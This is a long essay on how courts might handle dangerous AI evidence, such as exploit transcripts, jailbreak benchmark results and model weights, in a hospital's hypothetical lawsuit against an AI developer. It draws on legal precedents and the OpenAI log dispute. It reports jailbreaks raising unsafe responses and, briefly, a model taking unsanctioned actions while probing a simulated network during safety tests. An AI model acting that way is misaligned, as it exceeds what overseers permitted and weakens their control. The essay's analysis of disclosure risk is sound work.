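A transcript usually shows one attack on one target, but a good method can be reused. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested eight models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to about 19%. These were known techniques, and some models barely changed or improved, so the average is a poor guide to what a new jailbreak could do to a particular model.

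All eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a jailbreak leaks for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can add a filter or retrain the model. Users of an open-weight model keep the copies they have, so the same leak can be permanent. If the leak is instead an elicitation method that improves a model's performance, such as a better set of hacking tools, the developer may have nothing to fix, because the method doesn't rely on a fault in the model.

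Software flaws can be extremely dangerous for a short time. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and word of it leaks a few days before the fix is ready. Attackers would race to break in before owners could update their sites.

A court exhibit describing the flaw during those days could endanger a large part of the web, but a few months later it would mainly threaten sites that had never installed the fix. For a hazard like this, briefly delaying production of the document may do more good than keeping it secret for years.

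Other flaws remain exploitable for much longer. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in the built-in software that starts a computer. Anthropic helped to patch it but warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Writing the fixes can also be slow. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt, a Microsoft presentation showed that Mythos Preview had found 90 critical bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April 2026 alone. A manager admitted that the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them.

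Others can find a flaw even if the transcript describing it stays secret. Google's AI independently found the same firmware flaw as Anthropic's, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), and an attacker's model might have found it too. Still, a leak could leave defenders with months less time to respond.

The people who find flaws also set deadlines for publishing them. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, will release details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not anyone has fixed it. The period will shrink to 30 days in 2028 (Mirko Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). Once the finder has published the details, a holder has little reason to keep them from a litigant, so it should set a review date for each flaw it withholds.

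Leaked access to a model without safeguards is worse than a single leaked flaw, because the user can ask the model for new flaws. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer cyber refusals, but Thesis9 notes that it is meant only for approved security users, whom OpenAI monitors. A thief with one of their logins would have the same help until OpenAI noticed. OpenAI could then cancel the login, but the thief would keep any exploit already saved. Buyers for such access probably exist. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers already use "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized connections to commercial models. The danger grows with the degree of access, from a few supervised prompts to unrestricted use.

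Material can leak even when everyone with access is trustworthy. On July 28, AISI detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It had been testing with the developers' filters off and with access to the open internet. In OpenAI's account of AISI tests under these conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. A court that gives one careful expert access to such a model must also consider what the model itself might send out.

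Weights come last because nobody can revoke a stolen copy. Their value to a thief declines as weaker, free models improve. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. On that evidence, stolen weights might give a criminal group an advantage for less than a year. But AISI cautions that the lag does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The stolen model also keeps all its capabilities after other models catch up.

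### When the order reverses

Material can become much less dangerous to leak as it ages. If a three-year-old model is weaker than models anyone can download, its weights would add almost nothing to what criminals already have. Martin reports the NCSC's view that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI in late 2026 were not new. A new flaw in widely used software would have been far more useful to those attackers than obsolete weights.

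The subject matters at least as much. A transcript that contained a correct and complete method for making a pathogen more dangerous could remain hazardous for decades, because nobody can patch the human body the way programmers can repair a browser within weeks. It would rank above almost any software flaw, and perhaps above a login that the holder could cancel the same afternoon.

The holder has to read the short documents too, because length is a poor guide to danger. A one-line summary that names the weak component in the hospital's remote-access software may be worse than a thousand pages about an attack on an invented network, which may be harmless if they rely on mistakes in that network.

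Scores can also be hazardous when they are specific enough. A table showing which free-to-download model complies most readily with requests about weapons would help anyone planning an attack choose a model, and the developers could not recall the copies. MLCommons faced this concern with a table of this kind.

### How MLCommons decided what to publish

MLCommons released its jailbreak results in October 2026. Maple and colleagues treated every release decision as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result. They judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than the harm they would typically expect. For each type of hazard, they asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful purpose, and how sophisticated the likely wrongdoers were. They also asked whether those people lacked information or physical resources. Someone holding evidence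 of a dangerous capability could usefully ask the same question, because another copy of a recipe adds little danger if would-be attackers already know it but cannot get the ingredients.

The consortium published an overall grade for each model. For each hazard, it combined the results of all eight models, so a reader can see that jailbreaks weakened safeguards on indiscriminate weapons overall, but not which model was weakest. It withheld the exact prompts, the reusable templates, the code and the identity of the attacks. It explained how its automated judge scored responses and how often the judge was wrong, but not the settings that a developer could use to game the scoring.

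MLCommons combined the results partly because of the danger, but also because it had used just 24 starting prompts for each hazard and its automated judge still made too many errors. It decided that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, which it could not yet calculate properly. It plans to publish more detailed results when it can, but for indiscriminate weapons it expects to publish only combined figures.

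For child sexual exploitation, it expects to do the opposite. Child-safety experts advised that a score for each model would help organizations that respond to such abuse. Although the content has no lawful purpose, a score about it is not necessarily dangerous.

These rules work better for publication than for a lawsuit. The hospital is suing one developer over one model, so an average of eight models would be nearly useless to it. A court can also limit a document to a few people. MLCommons similarly keeps the full records for authorized auditors and researchers under controlled conditions, and one of its member organizations has already reviewed the attack code.

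### How many people should see it

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose that each of n people leaks an item with probability p, through carelessness, theft or intent, and that they do so independently. Each person keeps it safe with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

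If p is 0.5%, the chance of a leak is about 3% with six readers and about 18% with 40. The 0.5% is illustrative and does not come from any study of lawyers or experts. A large lawsuit could plausibly have 40 readers, counting paralegals, consultants and the people who run the document system.

The chance of a leak also grows the longer people have access. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking the item in a year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it during a three-year case is about 9% with six readers and 45% with 40. This is a good reason to give access late and end it early. But if most users will have patched a flaw within six months, only a leak in those six months would do much damage.

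The assumption of independence is wrong. All the readers may use one document-hosting company, and a single break-in there would expose every copy. If such a break-in has a 2% chance, on top of the readers' individual risks over the same period, the total risk of a leak is about 5% with six readers and about 20% with 40. A shorter list still lowers the risk, but never below 2%. A reader who knows that 39 others have the file may also take less care with it, or may expect that nobody could trace a leak, so p could rise as the list grows.

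The probability of a leak has to be considered together with the severity of the harm. If a leak of the test scores would do one unit of harm and a leak of a working exploit would do 1,000, the expected harm from sharing the scores with 40 readers is about 0.18 units. The expected harm from sharing the exploit is about 30 units with six readers and five units with a single reader, which is still more than 27 times the figure for the scores.

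Cutting the list of readers therefore can't make the exploit as safe as the scores. The holder has to make each reader less likely to leak, perhaps by having them read the file on a guarded computer that they cannot copy from, or make a leak less harmful by waiting for a patch or removing the commands. A very short list also leaves fewer people to catch a mistake in the developer's account. In the hospital's case, 40 people could reasonably read the scores and the caveats while one or two experts examined the exploit under guard.

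## Testing whether a claimed danger is real

Suppose the developer tells the judge that the exploit transcript is too dangerous to show anyone outside the company, even one expert under guard. The hospital can't contradict this, because its lawyers have never seen the transcript. The judge has only the developer's word, and the developer could lose the case if a jury saw the transcript.

The developer still has to give reasons. A party seeking a protective order must show good cause, and in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1986) a federal appeals court held that broad claims of harm, without specific examples or reasoning, are not enough. That ruling concerned cigarette companies' internal documents, so it offers little guidance on what a specific claim about an information hazard would contain. A judge, or an official hearing a similar plea, could get a specific claim by asking the holder of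 the information six questions. The table gives answers the developer might offer in the hospital's case, each specific enough to check.

| Question for the holder | An answer someone could check |
| --- | --- |
| What misuse would the material enable? | A reader could copy the commands and take control of any server running last year's version of the remote-access software |
| Who could do it? | Ransomware groups with ordinary skills, without a password or inside help |
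| What does it add to public sources? | The software's maker has announced the flaw, but nobody has published a working exploit |
| Can the holder separate the hazardous part? | The commands fill 14 of the transcript's 900 pages, and the rest could go to the hospital's lawyers now |
| When will the danger end? | Probably by June, when most users should have installed the fix |
| What does the holder gain from secrecy? | The same pages would help the hospital prove that the developer knew what its model could do |

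The developer is unlikely to volunteer the last answer, but the judge can usually work it out from the hospital's claims. Who could carry out the misuse matters because some readers would gain much more from the transcript than others. A foreign intelligence service could probably find the flaw without it, while a small criminal group might not.

Comparison with public sources will often show whether a claimed danger is real, but the Supreme Court has accepted that confirming a widely known fact can still do harm. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a prisoner whom the CIA had tortured sought evidence about a secret site widely reported to be in Poland. In an opinion quoted in Medill on the Hill's *Supreme Court rules government can withhold information about alleged CIA black site* (2022), Justice Breyer agreed with the government that public information can sometimes remain a state secret.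 Courthouse News reports that Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, saw no evidence that making the government acknowledge "what the world already knows to be true" would do further harm.

Both views are partly right about AI evidence. If an anonymous post claims that the remote-access software has a flaw, a transcript confirming the flaw would save attackers from having to test the claim. But if researchers have already published a working exploit, attackers would gain little from that confirmation.

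Justice Kagan's opinion in the same case shows why a judge should ask whether the dangerous material can be separated from the rest. According to SCOTUSblog, she noted that the government's security concerns all related to the location of the detention sites, while Zubaydah also wanted evidence about how his captors had treated him. She would have let the trial court separate the two, but the majority ordered the case dismissed. A developer that withholds a whole transcript should have to explain why the hospital cannot have the pages that contain no commands.

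### A template for researchers

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a similar procedure for researchers who want to withhold part of their work. A committee must fill in and sign a template with five parts:

- a threat model, meaning who could misuse the item, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect
- whether redaction, combining results or controlled access would reduce the danger
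- which of four levels of disclosure applies, from fully public to delayed release
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

If any part is missing, that alone is a reason to refuse the restriction. This would be a good rule for a court to borrow, because a holder could no longer win a restriction by describing a frightening outcome without supplying the other parts.

The template includes most of what a judge needs to consider, but it has no separate question about what the item adds to public sources. A committee could consider this when it estimates the expected harm, but it could also forget to. The template also has no question about what the holder gains from secrecy. Navaie deals with self-interest through the membership of the committee, which must include a safety reviewer from outside the study, and normally an outside expert, alongside the lead researcher. A court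 cannot give the developer a vote on its own objection, so the judge has to ask about the developer's interests directly.

Navaie would also have the committee publish a short log entry naming its members, the kind of material withheld and the review date. Anyone could then challenge the restriction for being too broad or outlasting its review date, or the committee for not being independent enough. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision. The hospital would find a challenge harder in a US court. It could ask the same judge to reconsider, but it would usually have to wait until the case ended to appeal a ruling on evidence.

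The procedure is still a proposal. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight research papers, with a second person scoring three of them, and does not present the code as validated. That exercise could test whether two people score a paper alike, but not whether a committee can tell a real hazard from an excuse.

### The secret report in *Reynolds*

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows what can happen when nobody outside the party holding the evidence checks its claim of danger. On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on an Air Force B-29 bomber during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving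 crew members.

The Air Force first refused to hand over the documents under its own regulations. When the trial judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, filed a formal claim of privilege. The service's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that it could not supply the material "without seriously hampering national security, flying safety and the development" of secret equipment. Harmon offered to let the widows question the survivors about anything unclassified. The judge ordered the government to let him read the documents so he could decide whether they were privileged. The government refused, so he treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages. An appeals court agreed with him.

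The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Vinson wrote that judges must not leave control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers", but that a judge should accept a secrecy claim without reading the document if the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but even the greatest need cannot force disclosure once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The Court doubted the widows' need because they had not accepted the offer to question the crew.

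The Court also saw nothing to suggest that the electronic equipment had caused the accident, and concluded that the widows could prove their case without any secret information. The same fact suggests that the Air Force could have blacked out the references to the equipment and handed over the pages about the engine. The Court did not make the Air Force explain why it couldn't do this. According to the Federation of American Scientists' description of his book, the scholar Louis Fisher argues that the justices had at least two valid alternatives. They could have ruled for the widows or had a judge read the report in private.

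The widows settled for 75% of the original award. The Air Force eventually declassified the report, and in early 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that such records were available and ordered them. The families concluded that the government had lied. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press agrees with them. It says the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without detail and otherwise described the negligence behind the accident. The ABA Journal, drawing on a review of Barry Siegel's book *Claim of Privilege*, also reports that the document contained signs of negligence but no secrets.

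One surviving widow and relatives of all three men asked the courts to set aside the settlement as a fraud on the court. Writing for a unanimous appeals panel in *Herring v. United States*, Judge Aldisert (2005) rejected the claim. The families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally committed fraud aimed at the court, and that the court was deceived. Because they were accusing Finletter and Harmon of lying under oath, they also had to show that the sworn statements could not reasonably be read as true.

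The outcome depended largely on what "its" meant in Finletter's objection to any disclosure of "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families said the word referred to the secret equipment. Aldisert thought it more naturally referred to the plane, and pointed out that the widows had read it that way in their own Supreme Court brief. The report did contain information about how the B-29 worked, so on that reading the statement could be true.

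Aldisert therefore did not have to decide whether disclosure would have harmed anyone. In a footnote, he mentioned details that might have mattered. The report identified the squadron running the project and revealed that the mission needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. A Soviet analyst might have wanted these facts, but the Air Force could probably have removed them without changing the account of the engine fire. The families had a strong argument that the government withheld too much, even though they could not prove that it lied.

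The vagueness of Finletter's claim helped the government, because the widows had nothing specific to challenge in 1953 and their families had no definite statement to disprove half a century later. If Finletter had been required to identify the dangerous passages and explain what an enemy could do with each, the courts could have tested his answer against the report. A private developer would find this test harder to avoid, because the privilege in *Reynolds* belongs to the government.

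### Bayer CropScience's security claim

On August 28, 2008, a tank exploded at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. Another tank, about 80 feet away, could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The second tank survived, and the company found no sign that methyl isocyanate had escaped. Investigators from the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, still began asking how much of the chemical the company kept and whether it could use a safer process.

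The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 restricts the release of "sensitive security information" about waterfront facilities, such as details that could help terrorists attack one. John Bresland, chairman of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, testified that Bayer had marked about 2,000 pages of investigative documents as sensitive security information, according to the board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses*. The board called off a public briefing planned for March 19, 2009, while it assessed the claim, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident*.

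A month later, the company's chief executive, William Buckner, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of William B. Buckner* that the company had legitimate security concerns but had also wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less methyl isocyanate or stop making it. He conceded that it had sought the security label partly from "a desire to prevent that public debate from occurring in the first place". For about a week in January, some managers had thought the law would let them keep information from the board altogether.

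Buckner also defended the company, writing that it had not withheld any information from the board on security grounds and had never asked the board to cancel the briefing. He said it had expected the security rules to stop it from fully defending its safety measures in public.

The hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012), suggests that most of the claim was unsound. Bayer had applied the labels itself, and the Coast Guard, which administers the rules, had reviewed none of the documents. When Bayer sent the marked documents to its outside lawyers, they judged that only 12% qualified. If that share applied to all 2,000 pages, about 240 deserved the label. Those lawyers worked for Bayer, so the true share may be even lower.

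The subcommittee's chairman described an internal presentation from January 13, two days before the board's investigators questioned employees about the chemical. The only reason listed in it for seeking confidentiality was a fear that the board would recommend storing less of the chemical or none. Buckner agreed that this was the reason given. When asked whether the company had discussed national security before then, he said the company had not yet understood the issue.

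In February a lawyer for Bayer told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to be "liberal" in deciding what to strike from its citations. The lawyer wanted the agency to remove references to any equipment, piping or document involving methyl isocyanate or chlorine. At the hearing, Coast Guard admiral James Watson said that this request did not fit any of the 16 categories of protected information.

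A self-interested motive is a good reason to check a claim of danger more carefully, but it does not make the claim false. Asking Bayer to separate the hazardous pages would have been more useful than judging its motives, because its own lawyers' answer would have freed 88% of the documents without an argument about anyone's honesty. A judge who looked only at motives might have rejected the whole claim, which would have been a mistake if some of the remaining 12% could have helped an attacker reach the tank.

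Some facts are harder to classify because they matter to both attackers and the public. The amount of methyl isocyanate in the tank could interest a terrorist, but people who live near the plant have good reason to want to know it. Even with an honest answer to every question, officials would still have to weigh the danger of publishing that number against the public's interest in knowing it.

### The cost of wrongly keeping evidence secret

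Withholding evidence can hurt people, even when a judge does it out of caution after hearing a plausible claim of danger. In a 2019 investigation, *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids*, Reuters examined 115 of the largest product-defect cases that federal courts had combined for joint handling over the previous 20 years. The products included drugs, cars and medical devices. In about half the cases, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety. The cases covered nearly 250,000 individual lawsuits over deaths and injuries. Where Reuters found such evidence under seal, judges had given no explanation 85% of the time.

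Reuters did not measure how many injuries publicity would have prevented, and it sampled only the largest cases. Companies generally justify such secrecy by citing commercial confidentiality, so the figures do not show how judges treat claims that a document could help criminals. They do suggest that judges often accept secrecy without recording why. If the judge in the hospital's case does that, a later court will be unable to review the reasons or tell whether they still apply.

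Evidence in AI lawsuits may never reach the court. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) reviewed disputes over AI and other automated systems, including chatbots and DNA analysis software. They found that barriers to evidence often determine whether a claim can go forward, and that many cases end before trial. They describe a "Catch-22" in which a person must justify a request for information but needs that information to do so. The hospital faces a similar problem, because it would have to know what the transcript contains to show that it is safe to disclose.

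Cen and colleagues' clearest figures come from disputes over TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a DNA sample is to have come from a particular person. Defendants wanted its source code so that their experts could look for errors. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties disputed it.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court decided that published descriptions of TrueAllele's methods and studies of its accuracy were sufficient without access to its code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that its supporters relied on, and ordered access to the code. The defense had pointed to an audit of a similar program called FST, whose code was available only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. The auditors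 found that FST left out some weak genetic data. Its documentation did not mention this omission, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

Most of the objections in these cases concerned trade secrets, cost and relevance rather than danger. The 21 refusals were not necessarily wrong, since a court may have had good evidence that the program worked. But the FST audit shows that a holder's own description can miss an important fault. Cen and colleagues found that when courts ordered disclosure, clear flaws in a system often led to a settlement. A developer hiding such a flaw would have a strong financial reason to raise any objection that works, and a claim of danger is hard for a judge to dismiss.

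### What judges can and cannot check

Holders have good arguments for deference, though these are stronger on some of the six questions than on others. Most judges have no technical training, so a judge who reads the transcript may be unable to tell a working exploit from a failed attempt, and could release the dangerous page while withholding the harmless one. Questions about the misuse, the likely attackers and the public sources will usually need a specialist. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge appoint a neutral expert, who could test the commands on an isolated copy of the software.

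A judge can check other answers without knowing how to program. If the developer says that the danger will end when users install a fix, the judge can set a date to ask whether they have. The judge can also find out how the developer has treated the transcript. If hundreds of employees can open it from their laptops, the developer will have trouble explaining why letting one expert read it in a locked room is an unacceptable risk. In the Bayer case, according to Representative Greg Walden, officials initially took the company's claims at face value partly because they were unfamiliar with how the rules applied to chemical plants. Watson doubted the lawyer's request after only a quick look at the list of categories.

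The risk that harmless pieces of information will combine into something dangerous is harder to test. Aldisert explained in his footnote in *Herring* that the court would have owed the government some deference on this point, because it was nearly impossible to know which trivial-looking details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. He cited *CIA v. Sims* (1985), in which the Supreme Court described how foreign intelligence services piece together scraps of information. The government also feared that scattered facts would be pieced together when it tried in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

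The hospital's case could easily raise the same problem. Suppose the developer blacks out the name of the vulnerable component but leaves in the test date. A skilled reader might compare the date with the software maker's list of fixes, guess which component it was, and study the fix to work out the flaw. Neither the date nor the list is dangerous alone. The judge should therefore ask what the transcript would add to the other information a reader could get, instead of asking whether each line is already public.

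A holder could argue in any lawsuit that a page would be dangerous when combined with other information. A developer that relies on this argument should have to list the other pieces, say where a reader would find them, and explain what they would reveal together. The neutral expert could then spend a week trying to rebuild the attack from the redacted transcript and the public sources, perhaps with an AI model running on the same isolated computer. If the expert succeeded, the developer would have proved its point. Failure would be weaker evidence that the transcript is safe to disclose, because a criminal group could spend much longer trying, but it would still be a better basis for a decision than an unexplained warning.

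Holders also point out that a court cannot take back a dangerous document once it has leaked. This is a strong reason to avoid guessing. If an exploit could hurt patients at hundreds of hospitals, even a 10% chance that it still works would justify restricting access to it. For the same reason, the end date should trigger a review rather than an automatic release, since users may install the fix more slowly than the developer expected.

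A wrong decision to withhold evidence can be just as final. The widows in *Reynolds* settled without seeing the report, and when their families later returned to court with it, the courts refused to reopen the case. The hospital could lose in the same way, and a dangerous model could stay on the market and harm other people because nobody outside the company knew what it could do.

The fact that disclosure cannot be undone is therefore a better reason to disclose in stages than to refuse outright. The judge could first have the neutral expert read the transcript at the developer's office, and then decide whether the hospital's expert needs to see it too. If the judge orders the developer to hand over the commands, the order should take effect only after a short delay, so that the developer can ask a higher court to block it.

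## Offering a safer substitute, and what refusal costs

Even if the neutral expert finds that the commands in the transcript still work, the hospital has to prove that the developer knew, before the attack, that its model could find and exploit software flaws. It may not need the commands for that, because a date, a test result and a list of the people who received the result could show what the developer knew without helping an attacker.

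The table lists the substitutes a holder can offer, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Substitute | What the hospital might receive | When a judge should reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed statement of fact | "By March 3, the safety team knew that the model could find unknown flaws and write working exploits" | The wording avoids something the parties dispute, such as which version of the model it was |
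| Formal admission | The word "admitted" beside the same sentence | The developer qualifies its answer until it means little |
| Summary with a witness | Six pages about the tests, and an engineer who answers questions under oath | The witness cannot explain how the developer ran the tests |
| Aggregate results | Success rates by month and type of target | The average hides the result that matters |
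| Sample | 300 of 10,000 transcripts, without the dangerous passages | The case depends on a rare event, or the developer picked the sample |
| Neutral expert's answer | "Yes, in eight tests, the first on February 11" | The parties reasonably disagree about what to ask |
| Staged production | Some of the above, then the transcript itself if they are not enough | Discovery is about to end, or the developer is not preserving the originals |

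### Statements, admissions and summaries

A stipulation, a statement of fact that both sides agree on, reveals nothing beyond its own words. The jury accepts it as true, but the hospital loses much of the evidence's force. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man accused of possessing a gun as a felon offered to concede his earlier conviction so that the jury would not hear what the crime had been. The Supreme Court sided with him but treated his case as an exception. Prosecutors can usually choose their own evidence, Justice Souter explained, because "a syllogism is not a story". The hospital could likewise object to replacing a transcript of the model taking over a network with one sentence read aloud. But an engineer could give the jury most of the story by describing the attack without the commands.

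To get a formal admission, the hospital can write a statement of fact and ask the developer to admit or deny it under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If the developer doesn't respond within 30 days, that generally counts as an admission. The admission settles the fact for that lawsuit unless the judge lets the developer withdraw it, but nobody can use it against the developer in another case. If the developer denies the fact and the hospital later proves it, the developer will usually have to pay the hospital's cost of proving it.

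A bare admission may still leave out too much, because negligence depends partly on what a reasonable company would have done with its knowledge. "We knew the model could exploit flaws" could describe one success in a thousand attempts or a reliable attack that took ten minutes, and these would call for very different precautions. A judge shouldn't let the developer end discovery with an admission that vague.

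A summary can supply the missing detail. Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party summarize records too long to examine conveniently in court, but the party must make the originals available to the other side. The developer would therefore need the hospital's consent or a court order to withhold the transcripts. The hospital can also question someone about the summary. Under Civil Rule 30(b)(6), the developer must choose someone to testify for the company and prepare them to give the information the company has or can reasonably get.

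This substitute is nearly useless if the witness is badly prepared. In a copyright case about ChatGPT, OpenAI chose Vincent Monaco to testify about its investigations into copied text. According to a news report reposted by Currier, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found Monaco woefully underprepared for questioning in January 2026. She ordered another three and a half hours of questioning and warned that she might recommend treating some of the answers as admissions. If the developer's witness could not explain the hacking tests, the hospital would have a good argument for seeing the records behind the summary.

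### Totals, samples and a neutral's answer

Suppose the developer ran 200 tests and the model wrote a working exploit in eight, all of them among the ten tests on remote-access software, the kind the hospital used. The success rate was only 4% overall but 80% on that kind of software. The developer should therefore break its results down by target, date and model version. It should also say who received them, because a score that nobody read is weak evidence of what the company knew. Totals are a poor substitute if the parties disagree about how hard the testers tried, since the hospital cannot use them to check.

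A random sample lets the hospital read real transcripts. It is good for measuring how often something happened, but bad for finding something that happened only a few times. If the hospital receives a fraction f of the transcripts, and k transcripts in the full set show a working exploit, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about

(1 − f)^k.

If ten of the developer's 10,000 transcripts show such an exploit, a sample of 300 would miss all ten about 74% of the time. To cut that chance to 5%, the hospital would need about 2,600 transcripts, roughly a quarter of the developer's records. A better plan would be for the developer to produce every transcript that its scoring software marked as a success, plus a random selection of the others in case the software missed some, and it could still remove the commands from all of them.

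A neutral expert could search all 10,000 transcripts and report only the answer to a question set by the judge, such as whether any test before release produced a working exploit for software in real use and, if so, when, how often and who learned of it. The hospital would lose the chance to notice something odd and follow it up. Rule 706, which governs court-appointed experts, reduces this problem by letting either side question the expert under oath. The expert should report what the records contain and leave the jury to decide whether the company "knew".

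Staged production can combine all of these. The developer might start with an admission and a table of scores, and the judge would order more only if the hospital showed what was still missing. The hospital could eventually receive the whole transcript, but the process may end before then. The main drawback is delay, because a reluctant developer could spend months on each stage. The judge should set dates at the start and order the developer to preserve every original, because otherwise the originals may be gone by the time a substitute proves inadequate.

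### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The copyright case in which Monaco testified shows how much can go wrong with a sample. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news outlets later joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record tens of billions of conversations with users, to see how often it repeated their articles.

On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that she thought it was too early to judge proportionality. The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, but OpenAI had to keep most of the logs it had already saved.

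The outlets asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, with identifying details removed, which the outlets accepted as a first step. OpenAI (2025) then changed its offer in a letter to the judge, proposing to use text matching to pick out the conversations that might be relevant. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. When she later refused to reconsider, she said that if OpenAI had never meant to produce the whole sample, it should not have spent time and money removing identifying details from all of it.

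*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) gives her reasons. Conversations that did not involve the outlets' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. She also thought users were protected well enough by the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. The first reason would also apply in the hospital's case. If the developer searched for "exploit" and produced only the matches, it could leave out attacks described in other words and the failures that showed how reliable the model was.

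OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was incompatible with Rule 26's proportionality requirement. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on January 5, 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so another judge could reasonably have chosen the text search. But Stein noted that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery. A holder therefore cannot assume that a judge will accept its substitute just because it is safer.

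The danger of disclosure is also hard to fit into a proportionality test, which weighs burdens against benefits. James Francis, a former magistrate judge quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* (2025), said that fitting privacy into proportionality means asking how much the right is worth, which he called "a very odd question". It is just as odd to ask how much it is worth to keep an exploit from being used against other hospitals. Still, the developer might have a stronger argument than OpenAI did. Stein gave the users' privacy less weight partly because they had voluntarily shared their conversations with the company, whereas the patients of other hospitals have not agreed to any risk.

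Redaction is also harder with exploits, because a transcript without its commands may no longer prove that the attack worked. A chat can still show a copied article after the user's name is removed.

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang said this had made the data "unusable". The company produced a more readable version on January 22, 2026, a week before fact discovery ended. In a motion for sanctions, the news outlets (News Plaintiffs, 2026) also complain that OpenAI replaced some of the conversations. They say it had deleted more than a million from the agreed sample and replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, but their figures add up to about 9%.

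If one conversation in 10,000 repeated an article, a random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 2,000 examples, and losing a tenth of them at random would barely affect the estimate. The outlets argue that the actual losses were not random, and that the final sample had too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up news online. If they are right, the sample's size doesn't help, because a larger sample with the same bias would be just as misleading.

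Days after Monaco's first deposition, the outlets asked for another set of conversations, from which OpenAI had already removed identifying details. On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million more conversations, a figure also given in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block repeated text. That made them better evidence of what the model would do without it. For the same reason, the hospital should ask for tests the developer ran before it added safeguards.

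The News Plaintiffs describe two of OpenAI's sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, which together match the 88 million. In May 2026 OpenAI told them that the larger set had, since April 2025, been on a computer they could inspect. If so, the two sides spent months fighting over 20 million conversations when the outlets could already inspect almost four times as many.

OpenAI denies hiding evidence, and its spokesperson called the claims "blatantly false allegations" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). The company accuses the outlets of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The motion was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

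### Sanctions under Rule 37

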